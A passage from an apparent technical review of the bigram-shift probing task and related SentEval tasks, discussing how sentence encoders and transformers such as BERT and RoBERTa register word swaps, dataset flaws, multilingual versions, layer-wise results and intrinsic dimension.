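| None (random weights) | 70.6% | 88.8% | 75.6% | 70.2 |
| Copying the sentence | 71.9% | 17.5% | 68.3% | 55.1 |
| Translation into French | 73.7% | 58.3% | 76.5% | 68.8 |
| Translation into German | 72.1% | 56.0% | 77.7% | 68.7 |
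| Translation into Finnish | 71.7% | 58.3% | 77.0% | 69.5 |
| Parse trees | 82.1% | 10.3% | 65.2% | 36.1 |
| Next sentence | 73.8% | 35.7% | 78.0% | 71.5 |
| Inference | 65.1% | 87.3% | 79.2% | 76.6 |

The encoder that detects swaps best ranks last on both practical tasks, and the weakest trained encoder at detecting swaps ranks first on both. Across the seven trained encoders, the rank correlation with sentence similarity is −0.5 for bigram shift and about 0.8 for word content. Seven encoders are too few for precise figures, but Conneau and colleagues compared more than 40 and also found that word content correlated positively with every downstream task. In their talk, they suggested that "maybe current downstream tasks are not the right ones".

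That correlation depends heavily on which encoders are compared. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, repeated the analysis with Perone and colleagues' 11 encoders. Word content had the weakest average correlation with the downstream tasks, at 0.04, and sentence length had the strongest, at 0.83. In the earlier analysis, length had correlated negatively with most of the tasks.

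The choice of encoders explains much of the reversal for word content. Conneau and colleagues compared variants of similar networks, some of which made words very hard to recover. Perone and colleagues included several averages of word vectors, which scored around 90% or more on word content but did only moderately well on downstream tasks. The transformer version of the Universal Sentence Encoder had the lowest word-content score, 54.2%, but was among the best on downstream tasks.

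The relation between bigram shift scores and performance on practical tasks is just as inconsistent. In Perone and colleagues' results, bigram shift scores have a rank correlation of 0.70 with sentiment scores on SST-2, a set of film reviews, but close to zero with sentence similarity scores. ELMo's three versions rank near the top on sentiment and near the bottom on similarity.

Wieting and Kiela's random projection of word vectors, an untrained encoder that ignores word order, averages 81.8 points over ten downstream tasks. Skip-thought and InferSent, two well-known trained encoders, average 82.4 and 84.5. A good result on these tasks was therefore almost no evidence that a vector kept word order. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych recommended adding harder tasks, on which bags of words and random projections would be less competitive.

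## The other probing tasks and their extensions

Bigram shift is one of ten probing tasks that Conneau and colleagues released with SentEval, a toolkit that also includes the downstream tasks. The other nine help interpret a bigram shift score. Two of them also use altered sentences, so they can show whether an encoder that captures word swaps also captures other kinds of alterations.

### The nine other tasks

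| Task and question | Example | Classes | Main control | Human bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length: how many words? | "The old dog chased a young cat" → shortest range | 6 | Ranges of equal width | 100% |
| Word content: which of 1,000 words does it contain? | "Everybody should step back" → "everybody" | 1,000 | Exactly one of the words per sentence, all of middling frequency | 100% |
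| Tree depth: how many levels does the parse tree have? | "One hand here, one hand there, that's it" → 5 | 8 | Sampling that separates depth from length | 84.0% |
| Top constituents: which phrases make up the top level? | "[Then] [very dark gray letters on a black screen] [appeared] [.]" → adverb phrase, noun phrase, verb phrase, full stop | 20 | Classes of equal size | 84.0% |
| Tense: is the main verb past or present? | "She left because it is late" → past | 2 | No main-verb form shared between training and test data | 85.0% |
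| Subject number: singular or plural? | "They work together" → plural | 2 | No subject form shared between training and test data | 88.0% |
| Object number: singular or plural? | "The dog chased the cats" → plural | 2 | No object form shared between training and test data | 86.5% |
| Odd man out: is one noun or verb a replacement? | "if it was real or a spoonful" (originally "ploy") | 2 | Frequency of the word pairs around the replacement | 81.2% |
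| Coordination inversion: have two clauses changed places? | "I can still feel each one, but they might be only memories" | 2 | Clause length | 85.0% |

The human bounds measure different things. Length and word content have a bound of 100% because a patient reader can always find the answer. The five tasks from tree depth to object number take their labels from the Stanford parser, and their bound is the parser's accuracy on 200 test sentences that one of the authors checked, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The bounds for the last two tasks come from readers attempting them, as does the 98% bound for bigram shift.

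The length and tree depth datasets can't be exactly balanced, although Conneau and colleagues describe all their datasets that way. Always giving the most common answer scores 20.0% on length and 17.9% on tree depth, whereas equal classes would give 16.7% and 12.5%.

### Replaced words and inverted clauses

In odd man out, the experimenters replaced a random noun or verb with another one. An arbitrary replacement would often create a rare word pair, which a probe could detect without information about the sentence's meaning. They therefore chose replacements whose pairs with the words before and after were about as common as the original pairs. No replacement word appeared in both the training and test sets.

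The second precaution probably had a side effect. Classifiers given only word counts or word-pair counts score 38.0% and 39.9%, far below the 50% expected by chance. In a two-way task, scores this low are as clear a sign of a regularity in the data as scores equally far above 50%. A word used as a replacement in training can occur in the test set only in its natural place, so a classifier that has learned to associate that word with altered sentences will tend to be wrong.

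Coordination inversion leaves both clauses grammatical. Mohebbi and colleagues give the example "the glass broke and i cut myself", which becomes "i cut myself and the glass broke". Only the expected order of events suggests that the second version is altered. They found that in BERT the inversion mainly changed the vectors of "and" and "but", while those of the other words hardly changed.

Readers found both tasks harder than bigram shift, but their measured accuracy may be too low. After filtering, the surveys averaged fewer than three judgements per sentence for these tasks, against 12 for bigram shift. If each reader were right about 76% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right 85% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 97%. Their mistakes are surely not independent, since some inverted sentences read perfectly well, so the real limit on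 human accuracy for coordination inversion is probably between 85% and 97%.

| Input or encoder | Bigram shift | Odd man out | Coordination inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers, majority verdict | 98.0% | 81.2% | 85.0% |
| Word-pair counts | 63.8% | 39.9% | 55.7% |
| Averaged fastText | 50.8% | 54.2% | 54.8% |
| BiLSTM, maximum, random weights | 70.6% | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| BiLSTM, maximum, translation into German | 72.1% | 73.4% | 76.2% |
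| BiLSTM, maximum, parse trees | 82.1% | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| BiLSTM, last vector, translation into German | 60.6% | 51.5% | 71.3% |
| BiLSTM, last vector, parse trees | 78.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% |

An encoder can be sensitive to swaps without being sensitive to odd sentences in general. The encoder in the last row detects most swaps but is at chance on replaced words. Replacing one noun with another leaves the grammatical categories in the same order, so training an encoder to write parse trees does little to make it register the change.

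Clause inversion also leaves a normal parse tree, which may be why training on translation helps more than training on parses on the coordination inversion task. On bigram shift, training on parses helps more. This reversal appears with both kinds of pooling. Mohebbi and colleagues found that BERT's averaged token vectors reached 91% on bigram shift, well above the best encoder of 2018, but only 76% on coordination inversion, about the same as the German translation encoder in the table.

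Classifiers can detect coordination inversion slightly better than chance without word order. Averaged fastText vectors, which discard order, score 54.8%. Conneau and colleagues treat this as random, but with 10,000 test sentences it is almost ten standard errors above chance. One possible cause is capital letters, because inverting the clauses changes which word begins the sentence.

The odd man out scores deserve more suspicion. With maximum pooling, the BiLSTM scores about 73% whether it has random weights or almost any kind of training, but Wieting and Kiela measured only chance accuracy for a similar untrained network. Conneau and colleagues also compared their untrained encoder with human readers on a sample in which 52% of the sentences were altered. The probe labeled 83% of the sample as altered, so it was wrong on at least 31% and scored at most 69%. That is hard to reconcile with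 73.3% on the full test set unless the sample was small.

Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) add to the doubt in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe*. They rebuilt most of the suite from Wikipedia, and their encoders averaged 50.5% on odd man out. The comparison isn't conclusive, because all their encoders were trained on inference data, which also gave the weakest result for Conneau and colleagues' BiLSTM with maximum pooling. Until someone reproduces the 73%, it is weak evidence that these encoders recognise an implausible word.

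### From one anomaly to another

A probe that detects swaps may have learned features specific to swaps, or it may rely on a more general signal that something is wrong with the sentence. To find out which, Wu and Ettinger trained a probe on one kind of anomaly and tested it on another.

Four tasks used altered versions of sentences such as "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike." The first swapped a modifier and its noun ("a scarf yellow"), the second a verb and its object ("a bike rides"), and the third the subject and object nouns. The fourth broke subject-verb agreement ("a man ... ride a bike") without moving any words. Each task had about 71,000 training sentences and 8,900 test sentences. The encoders were InferSent, skip-thought, GenSen (a recurrent encoder trained on several tasks, including parsing), BERT and RoBERTa.

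The table gives the accuracy of a probe tested on the anomaly it was trained on, and of the best probe trained on one of the other three anomalies. The transfer accuracies are calculated from the differences listed in the paper's appendix.

| Anomaly in the test | Skip-thought, same anomaly | Skip-thought, best transfer | BERT, same anomaly | BERT, best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier and noun | 71.8% | 54.1% | 83.5% | 74.1% |
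| Verb and object | 87.1% | 57.0% | 93.6% | 84.5% |
| Subject and object nouns | 59.0% | 51.8% | 81.2% | 72.5% |
| Agreement | 75.7% | 55.3% | 87.5% | 70.3% |

With skip-thought, the probe loses most of its ability to detect anomalies when it is tested on a different type from the one it was trained on. InferSent and GenSen behave similarly. BERT loses between 9 and 17 points but stays far above chance, and RoBERTa also transfers well. The agreement row is the best evidence for a general signal, because the probe was trained only on reordered sentences, with no wrong verb endings. But the drop from 87.5% to 70.3% means that much of what the probe uses is specific to each anomaly.

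An encoder may carry a general signal even when transfer accuracy is low. A transferred probe keeps the threshold it learned in training, and if the new anomaly moves the vectors less, the probe may classify nearly every sentence as intact and score close to 50%. A measure that ignores the threshold, such as the AUC that Klubička and Kelleher used, would distinguish this case from an absence of signal.

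Wu and Ettinger also trained probes on bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion and tested them on the four new anomalies. For BERT, the best of these probes reached 78.8% on the verb and object anomaly but 63.9% on the agreement anomaly. Of the three tasks, bigram shift most often transferred best, especially to the two anomalies that swap neighbouring words or phrases. Those alterations are so similar to bigram shift that some of the transfer can be explained without a general anomaly signal. Training on several anomalies at once usually lowered transfer slightly.

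The probes were also run on 10,000 unaltered sentences from the subject-number task. Each of the three BERT probes trained on reordering wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 4.9% of them. Of the sentences that at least one probe flagged, all three flagged 7.3%, compared with about 0.05% if their mistakes had been independent. The sentences flagged by all three were often fragments or awkward constructions, such as "Fireworks, animals woven of fire and women dancing with flames." This agreement is consistent with the probes detecting the same kind of oddity, but they were trained on a different mix of texts and could also have agreed because of whatever was unusual about fiction.

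The general signal may be low probability. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict hidden words from their context, and almost any anomaly makes the surrounding words harder to predict. Wu and Ettinger accept that their tests can't separate this from knowledge of grammar. They found that removing function words such as "a" and "the" substantially lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's scores on the three reordering tasks, but the scores stayed well above chance. The probes therefore rely partly on the rough positions of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and partly on finer detail.

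These results make a high bigram shift score weaker evidence that a transformer keeps word order. Some of the score may come from a signal that also responds to a wrong verb ending, and that signal doesn't record which word came first.

### Faults of the suite

Averaged fastText vectors score 89.1% on tense, 82.1% on subject number and 79.8% on object number, even though they can't identify the main verb or the subject by position. The correct answer is usually also the most common value in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues found this in 95.2% of the tense sentences, 75.9% of the subject-number sentences and 78.7% of the object-number sentences. An encoder that recorded only whether most verbs were past or present could therefore outscore every encoder they tested on tense, where the best score was 91.5%.

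A stricter test would use only sentences in which the majority gives the wrong answer, such as "She left because it is late and the roads are icy." The existing test sets contain about 480 such sentences for tense and 2,400 for subject number. An encoder that tracks only the majority would score below chance on them.

The parser's errors, which the parse-trained encoders learned to copy, distort scores on the same tasks. On subject number, where an estimated 12% of the labels are wrong, the parse-trained BiLSTM with maximum pooling matches 95.1% of the labels, so it must copy more than half of the mistakes. The probe may also contribute to these errors, because every probe learns from 100,000 of the parser's labels. Even averaged fastText vectors, which are trained without a parser, score 4 points above the bound on tense, although a bound based on 200 sentences is too imprecise for that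 gap to mean much.

Some of the labeling errors in the subject-number task are easy to see. Mohebbi and colleagues found many singular names ending in "s" labeled "plural", including the subjects of "Justus was an unusual man" and "Jess had never done anything this wild in her life", and left the task out of their analysis for this reason. Such labels raise the score of a probe that treats a final "s" as plural and lower the score of one that correctly classifies "Jess" as singular.

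Several tasks also leave little room for better models to score higher. In *RuSentEval*, Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues (2021) ran logistic regression on the averaged token vectors of five multilingual transformers.

| Task | Averaged fastText | Five transformers, best layer of each |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 87.8% | 87.3% to 89.1% |
| Sentence length | 54.8% | 95.8% to 97.3% |
| Word content | 91.6% | 82.3% to 93.8% |
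| Bigram shift | 50.8% | 79.3% to 85.7% |
| Tree depth | 32.3% | 40.9% to 42.7% |

The fastText column repeats Conneau and colleagues' results with logistic regression. On English tense, transformers score almost the same as an average of fixed word vectors, so the task can't usefully rank stronger models either. Scores seem to be limited to just under 90%, probably because of the labels. On the Russian version, which uses different annotations, all five scored between 98.2% and 99.8%. Bigram shift remains more useful, because its labels don't depend on a parser and averaged vectors do no better than chance on it.

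Tree depth scores are far from the ceiling but hard to interpret. The transformers do no better than Conneau and colleagues' BiLSTM with random weights and maximum pooling, which scored 43.1% with logistic regression. An untrained network is unlikely to contain more grammar than a trained transformer, so a more likely explanation is that averaging and a linear probe are poorly suited to recovering depth.

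### The suite in other languages

Bigram shift looks like the easiest task to extend to other languages, since it needs no parser or annotation. The X-Probe datasets cover English, French, German, Spanish and Russian, with 100,000 training sentences per task in each language. Ravishankar and colleagues left out the top-constituents task because Wikipedia's sentences are too uniform in structure. They trained six encoders on English natural language inference data. Then, for each of the other languages, they trained an encoder to give a translated sentence the same vector as its English original.

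On bigram shift, the average over all languages and encoders was 55.8%. This is similar to the weak results for InferSent, which was trained on the same kind of data, and it reflects that training more than the languages. Russian had the lowest scores on most tasks but the highest on bigram shift, at 57% to 58%, compared with 54% to 57% for English. If the encoders represented word order through grammar, the Russian swaps should have been harder to detect, for reasons the next part explains. The probes may instead have relied on a few easy cases, such as a moved capital letter or punctuation mark, since the paper mentions no rule against swapping these.

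Eger and colleagues extended the suite to Turkish, Russian and Georgian. Parsers for these languages were unreliable or, for Georgian, unavailable, so they took grammatical labels from existing annotated corpora and relied on length, word content and bigram shift, which need no annotation. They concluded that results for English do not transfer to other languages. They also summarise an earlier comparison that found mostly similar results for English and Polish. It left out bigram shift on the grounds that word order may matter little in Polish.

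*IndicSentEval* (2024) covers eight tasks in six Indian languages. For bigram shift, its developers selected each sentence for alteration with a probability of 0.2. If they did not rebalance the data afterwards, a probe could reach about 80% accuracy by labelling every sentence "intact".

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, translated the English datasets for four tasks (length, tree depth, top constituents and coordination inversion) into French and Chinese. They recomputed labels that translation could change, such as length. They then set to zero the 1% of a language model's parameters that mattered most across all three languages. Probe accuracy fell on every task in every language, with the largest drops on top constituents and coordination inversion. However, the damage was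 so severe that these drops are weak evidence about grammar in particular. In one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million.

Translation works for coordination inversion because a translator can usually keep the clauses in the order given. It would not work for bigram shift, because a translator who reads "What you are doing out there?" is likely to produce a normal question, which would still be labeled "altered". The words have to be swapped after translation, which requires knowing which swaps the new language forbids.

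### What a swap tests where word order is free

In Russian, "sobaka ukusila cheloveka" means "the dog bit the man". Reordering the words as "cheloveka ukusila sobaka" changes the emphasis but not who bit whom, because the endings mark the dog as subject and the man as object. To say that the man bit the dog, a speaker changes the word forms to give "chelovek ukusil sobaku". A bag of vectors with a separate vector for each form can therefore distinguish the two events, although it doesn't encode order. An encoder that discards word order loses less meaning in Russian than in English.

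Random swaps in such a language often produce acceptable sentences. Mikhailov and colleagues found examples in the Russian data from X-Probe and from Eger and colleagues, including a sentence about Phaedra and Theseus that is labeled "altered" but is syntactically correct. They give no overall rate, but if such sentences are common, a low score could mean that the encoder modeled the language well.

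The Russian version, NShift, alters only patterns in which the order is fixed, such as a preposition and its noun. For example, "v shkolu" ("to school") becomes "shkolu v". The five transformers scored between 78.6% and 86.9% on this task, close to their range on English bigram shift, while classifiers using counts of short character and token sequences scored near chance. The similar scores don't show that the transformers are equally sensitive to word order in both languages, because a probe for NShift has only a short list of patterns to learn, whereas English bigram shift can swap adjacent words almost anywhere in a sentence.

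Taktasheva and colleagues compared English, Swedish and Russian without training probes. For each of 10,000 sentence pairs per task and language, they reconstructed grammatical trees for the intact and altered sentences from a transformer's attention weights, and measured how much the alteration reduced accuracy. Rearranging a single phrase or rotating clauses lowered accuracy only slightly in all three languages, while a full shuffle lowered it much more. In Russian, more of the attention components were unaffected, particularly when clauses moved. One would expect this if the models had learned that Russian allows more word orders, but the Russian trees were also less accurate to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

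In languages that mark roles with word endings, corrupting those endings may be a closer counterpart to the swap test. Eger and colleagues included such a task in all four of their languages. They replaced the verb in half of the sentences with another of its forms, as in "They works together". Unlike a swap, this changes which words are in the sentence, so a bag of vectors is no longer certain to score 50%. It scored 56.5% in Wu and Ettinger's English version, and the bag's score would have to replace chance as the baseline.

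## Where transformers register a swap, layer by layer

A transformer computes a new vector for every token at each layer, so there are many possible sentence vectors to test. Probing each layer shows how early a swap can be detected, and comparing tokens within a layer shows which tokens' vectors encode it.

### One probe for each layer

The experimenter passes each sentence through the frozen model once and stores the token vectors from every layer, then pools the vectors within each layer and trains a separate probe on each layer's pooled vectors. A model with 12 layers gets 12 scores. To report only the best layer, the experimenter should choose it using the validation sentences, because the highest of 12 test scores is probably high partly by luck.

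A rising curve means that more of the information about the sentence survives pooling, or that the probe can extract it more easily. Later layers can't contain more information about the sentence than earlier ones, because each layer is computed from the one before it.

Detecting a swap depends heavily on the pooling rule. In BERT, every token can attend to every other, so the special token at the start can gather information from the whole sentence. But its input vector is the same for every sentence, so any trace of a swap has to reach it through attention. Averaging the token vectors includes those of the swapped words directly.

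In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself. If every sentence starts with the same special token, that token's vector is identical for all of them at every layer, and a probe on it must score 50%. The remaining options are to probe the last token or an average. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, chose the last token because only it can draw on the whole input, and because the model predicts the next token from it. But information about an early swap then has to travel to the end of the sentence, a problem that also held back BiLSTMs with last-vector pooling. Averaging shortens that distance but includes vectors that can't have changed. If the fifth and sixth words of a 12-word sentence change places, the vectors of the first four words stay the same.

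### Scores for BERT and RoBERTa

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) ran Conneau and colleagues' test suite on every layer of BERT, using the special first token as the sentence vector. They reported that the early layers capture surface features such as length, the middle layers syntax, and the top layers meaning. Mohebbi and colleagues repeated the tests with the average of the other tokens and listed how much each score changed. Subtracting these changes from their scores gives approximate scores for the first token, which may be off by a point because of rounding.

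The last column of the table comes from the paper on MoLEx, a method for fine-tuning models by mixing their layers (Teo and Nguyen, 2025). Teo and Nguyen number RoBERTa's layers from 0 to 11, but the table uses 1 to 12.

| Layer | BERT, average | BERT, first token (by subtraction) | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 72% | 55% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 84% | 65% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 87% | 73% | 73.3% |
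| 5 | 88% | 81% | 78.0% |
| 6 | 90% | 82% | 81.8% |
| 7 | 91% | 83% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 91% | 84% | 82.3% |
| 9 | 91% | 87% | 83.6% |
| 10 | 91% | 87% | 83.1% |
| 11 | 90% | 86% | 82.6% |
| 12 | 89% | 87% | 85.3% |

With averaging, most of the rise in accuracy happens by layer 3. The first token is 19 points behind there, and it reaches 87% only at layer 9, while the average reaches it at layer 4. The layer that appears to register a swap therefore depends on whether the experimenter tests the average or the first token. BERT's early layers already mark the swap on some of the tokens, and the information reaches the first token later.

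Teo and Nguyen don't state how they pooled RoBERTa's tokens, but they probably used the first token's vector, since they followed the set-up of Jawahar and colleagues. Their scores also suggest this. On the 1,000-word task, no layer scores above 18.3%, whereas averaged token vectors from other transformers score above 80% at their best layer. RoBERTa's results also closely match those of BERT's first token in layers 1 to 4.

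Some of the RoBERTa probes may have failed to train. On coordination inversion, the first layer scores 57.5% and the next three score exactly 50.00%, as if the probe gave every sentence the same answer. The first layer also scores exactly 50.00% on bigram shift. That layer could simply lack the signal, since BERT's first token also starts near 50%, but this score is not good evidence that it does.

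Some researchers have questioned the neat order from surface features to meaning across layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), as summarised by Mohebbi and colleagues, found that most syntactic information in BERT sits in a few layers, while information about meaning is spread across the whole network. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in their survey *A Primer in BERTology*, found this spread unsurprising because all of language involves meaning.

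The scores for averaged BERT vectors support part of the order. Accuracy on tense and object number, which are classed as semantic tasks in the suite, hardly changes across layers, staying between 87% and 89% for tense and between 82% and 86% for object number. But averages of fixed word vectors also do well on these tasks, so the tasks are poor guides to where BERT computes meaning. The two tasks with reordered sentences are more informative. At layer 3, the probe detects swaps with 84% accuracy and inverted clauses with only 60%. Accuracy on inverted clauses rises to 76% at layer 9. BERT seems to register a local error in earlier layers than an implausible order of events, although both scores peak in the upper half of the network.

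Sentence length, unlike swaps, becomes harder to detect in later layers. When Mohebbi and colleagues used a probe to estimate the exact number of words, its accuracy fell from 91% at the first layer to 44% at the last. They attribute the drop to position encodings, which enter only at the input, fading in later layers. In the upper layers, mainly sentence-ending tokens, such as the full stop, still show clear signs of their position. Swap detection stays near 90% in those layers, so a high bigram shift score there is not evidence that the vector still records each word's position.

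### Finding the tokens that carry the signal

Mohebbi and colleagues used a three-step attribution method to find out which tokens the probe relies on. Attribution methods divide credit for a prediction among the parts of the input.

1. Train a probe on the averaged token vectors of one layer. For a given sentence, let y be the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to the average h_avg. This is a list of numbers showing how fast y changes when each number in the average changes.
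3. Multiply the gradient by each token's vector h_i, number by number, and add up the results: score_i = (∂y/∂h_avg) · h_i.

Suppose the gradient is (0.1, −0.2) and three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (4, −3) and (1, 1). Their scores are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.1, so the second token supports the correct answer most. These scores show how the probe uses BERT's vectors, not what BERT itself uses to make predictions.

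Mohebbi and colleagues then compared these attribution scores with the position of the swap. For each sentence, they wrote a list with 1 for every token of the two swapped words and 0 for every other token. For "the dog old chased a young cat", the list is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 if each word is one token. They computed the rank correlation between this list and the scores, then averaged it over the test sentences. In altered sentences, the correlation rose markedly over the first few layers. In intact sentences, the scores showed no such pattern at the same positions.

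In a second comparison, which did not need a probe, Mohebbi and colleagues measured the cosine distance between a token's vector in the intact sentence and its vector after the swap. Across the layers, the distance for swapped tokens largely rose and fell with probe accuracy. They concluded that BERT encodes the unusual word order in the vectors of the words that moved.

They traced this to self-attention by measuring how much each token contributes to every other token's new vector. The measure combines the attention weight with the size of the vector it multiplies, because a large weight on a tiny vector has little effect. After a swap, the contributions changed mostly among the swapped words and their neighbours. The changes spread a little further in higher layers but stayed centred on the swap.

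The attributions were also stable when the probe was trained on a tenth of the sentences, correlating with the original attributions at 0.84 on average across the layers. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of one heavily trained probe.

The distances are harder to interpret than the attributions. A swapped word has a new position and new neighbours, so its vector would change even if the new order were acceptable. A large distance therefore shows that the model registers the move, but not necessarily as an error. Comparing acceptable with unacceptable swaps of the same kind of words would help to separate the effect of moving a word from the effect of making an error.

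### Why averaging doesn't hide the swap

A signal in two tokens could easily disappear when a probe receives only the average of 20. A simple model shows when it survives. Suppose a swap moves the vectors of two tokens by δ each in the direction that the probe measures. The average of n tokens then moves by 2δ/n. Suppose also that, in this direction, token vectors vary independently from one another with standard deviation σ, so their average varies with standard deviation σ/√n. The signal relative to the noise is

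(2δ/n) / (σ/√n) = 2δ / (σ√n).

The signal shrinks as 1/n, but averaging also reduces the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls only as 1/√n. If δ is three times σ, the ratio is 2.7 for a five-token sentence and 1.3 for a 20-token one. With normally distributed noise, the best threshold would classify about 91% of the five-token sentences correctly and 75% of the 20-token ones.

These percentages are only illustrative, because real token vectors are not independent and a probe can combine many directions. But the model shows how a change to two token vectors can still be detectable after averaging, and it gives another reason to report accuracy by sentence length. The direction of the shifts also matters, because equal and opposite shifts in the two swapped tokens would leave the average unchanged, however large they were.

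### Larger blocks and phrase boundaries

Bigram shift tests order at the smallest scale. Alleman and colleagues used their block shuffles and phrase swaps to see how sensitivity to larger stretches develops in BERT. They didn't train a probe. Instead, they standardised each dimension of the token vectors, put the vectors of the altered sentence back into the original word order, and measured how far they had moved:

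distortion = ‖Z − Z′‖ / √(Td),

where Z and Z′ hold the standardised vectors of the intact and the realigned altered sentence, T is the number of words and d is the number of dimensions. This is the typical difference per number. A value of 0 means no change. A value near √2, or about 1.41, means that the vectors differ as much as two random draws would, because the difference between two independent standardised numbers has a variance of 2.

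Shuffling single words or small blocks distorted the vectors from the early layers on. Shuffling larger blocks barely changed the early layers' vectors and distorted only those deeper in the network. Alleman and colleagues infer that early layers build their vectors from short contexts and later layers from longer ones. This fits the probing results, in which probes on BERT's averaged vectors detect a swap of neighbouring words by layer 3 but detect inverted clauses only in later layers.

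Distortion depended on grammar as well as distance. Swapping two whole phrases caused less distortion than swapping two stretches of the same lengths that cut across phrases, even in the vectors of words that had not moved. Swapping adjacent words caused more distortion when a phrase boundary separated them, and distortion grew with the number of boundaries between them. This relation became stronger in higher layers. In models with random weights, distortion was flat across the layers for every alteration, so the pattern comes from training.

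These results concern the full set of token vectors. The measure compares each word's vector before and after a swap, so it counts changes that might cancel in an average. The results therefore don't establish that a single sentence vector reflects phrase boundaries. A probe trained on pooled vectors from phrase swaps and their matched controls would test that directly.

### What fine-tuning changes

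Many users of BERT-style models fine-tune them, or continue their training on a practical task. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested how this affects bigram shift. They used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller model that applies the same weights at every layer. Their fine-tuning tasks included CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and SST-2, the sentiment task with film reviews. During fine-tuning, the task's classifier received only the last layer's vector for the special first token.

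They froze the fine-tuned models and trained linear probes on each layer, once with the first token and once with the average of all tokens. The table gives the change in bigram shift accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Model | CoLA, first token | CoLA, average | SST-2, first token | SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
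| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

The lower layers changed much less, by at most 2.4 points in any of these conditions.

Models appeared to register swaps better after fine-tuning on grammar judgments (CoLA) and worse after fine-tuning on sentiment. Much of the CoLA gain probably comes from moving information that was already in the other tokens into the first token, which the CoLA classifier reads. If fine-tuning had made the models much more sensitive to word order, the average over tokens should have gained about as much as the first token. It gained only a fifth to a third as much, and the fine-tuned first token did not clearly outperform the original model's average.

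The losses after SST-2 look less like information moving between tokens, since the average also lost 2.7 to 4.9 points. Sentiment depends heavily on which words are present, so the model had little need to preserve signs of a swap to learn the task. But a linear probe can't distinguish information the model has discarded from information it now stores in a less accessible form. Mosbach and colleagues caution against treating either gains or losses as direct evidence of changed linguistic knowledge.

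A swap-test score applies only to the version of the model that was tested. The original BERT and a BERT adapted to sentiment analysis can score several points apart, especially in the upper layers and when the first token's vector represents the sentence.

### Larger models and intrinsic dimension

Cheng and colleagues extended the layer-by-layer test to five left-to-right models with about 7 billion parameters each: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each has 32 layers and token vectors of 4,096 numbers. Besides probing each layer, they measured its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to describe its vectors locally with little loss. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two coordinates can locate any point on it.

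Their estimate uses the distances between neighbouring vectors. If points lie evenly on a surface of dimension d, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d, so including twice as many neighbours means multiplying the distance by 2^(1/d). That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimator divides the distance to each point's 2k-th neighbour by the distance to its k-th, with k often around 32, and finds the value of d that best fits the ratios for all points.

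They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last-token vectors of 20-word extracts from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. It was far below 4,096 at every layer and rose to a peak in the middle of the network. In four of the models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

On bigram shift, odd man out and coordination inversion, probe accuracy reached or came close to its highest level within the peak in dimension, then generally stayed there. Cheng and colleagues published these scores only as curves. Accuracy on sentence length fell sharply from about the start of the peak, much as it falls across BERT's layers. In OPT the dimension peaks later, and accuracy on the three tasks also levels off later. This is a useful check, because two quantities that both rise towards the middle of a network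 could easily coincide by accident.

Cheng and colleagues also retrained their probe, a network with 200 hidden units, on shuffled labels. Accuracy stayed at chance, which is almost inevitable when random labels are assigned to whole sentences.

The peak disappeared when the models processed shuffled text, which suggests that it depends on the structure of language. But Cheng and colleagues shuffled tokens across a whole corpus rather than within each sentence, then cut the result into extracts, so each extract mixed words from unrelated texts. This removed the topic as well as the word order. Shuffling the tokens within each extract of the original text would show how much of the peak depends on order alone.

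*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares simpler constructions, such as clauses joined side by side, with more complex ones, such as clauses placed one inside another, in six language models. The more complex constructions had higher intrinsic dimension, and the layers where the difference emerged varied by construction. Intrinsic dimension therefore responds to sentence structure as well as to topic. But it is a property of a set of vectors, so it can't show whether any one sentence contains a swap.

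### The same peak and the human brain

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, repeated the experiment with linear probes on six models from the OPT and Pythia families. They again used the last token, and included bigram shift among the tasks that require more than surface information. Accuracy on those tasks was highest around the peak in intrinsic dimension. The earlier study used a non-linear probe, so the pattern is less likely to depend on the type of probe.

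They mainly asked why the middle layers of language models predict brain activity best. They fitted linear maps from each layer's vectors to brain recordings from people listening to podcasts. Some recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and others from electrodes placed on the brain.

| Model | Layers | Peak in intrinsic dimension | Best layer for fMRI | Best layer for electrodes |
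|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| OPT-1.3b | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| OPT-13b | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
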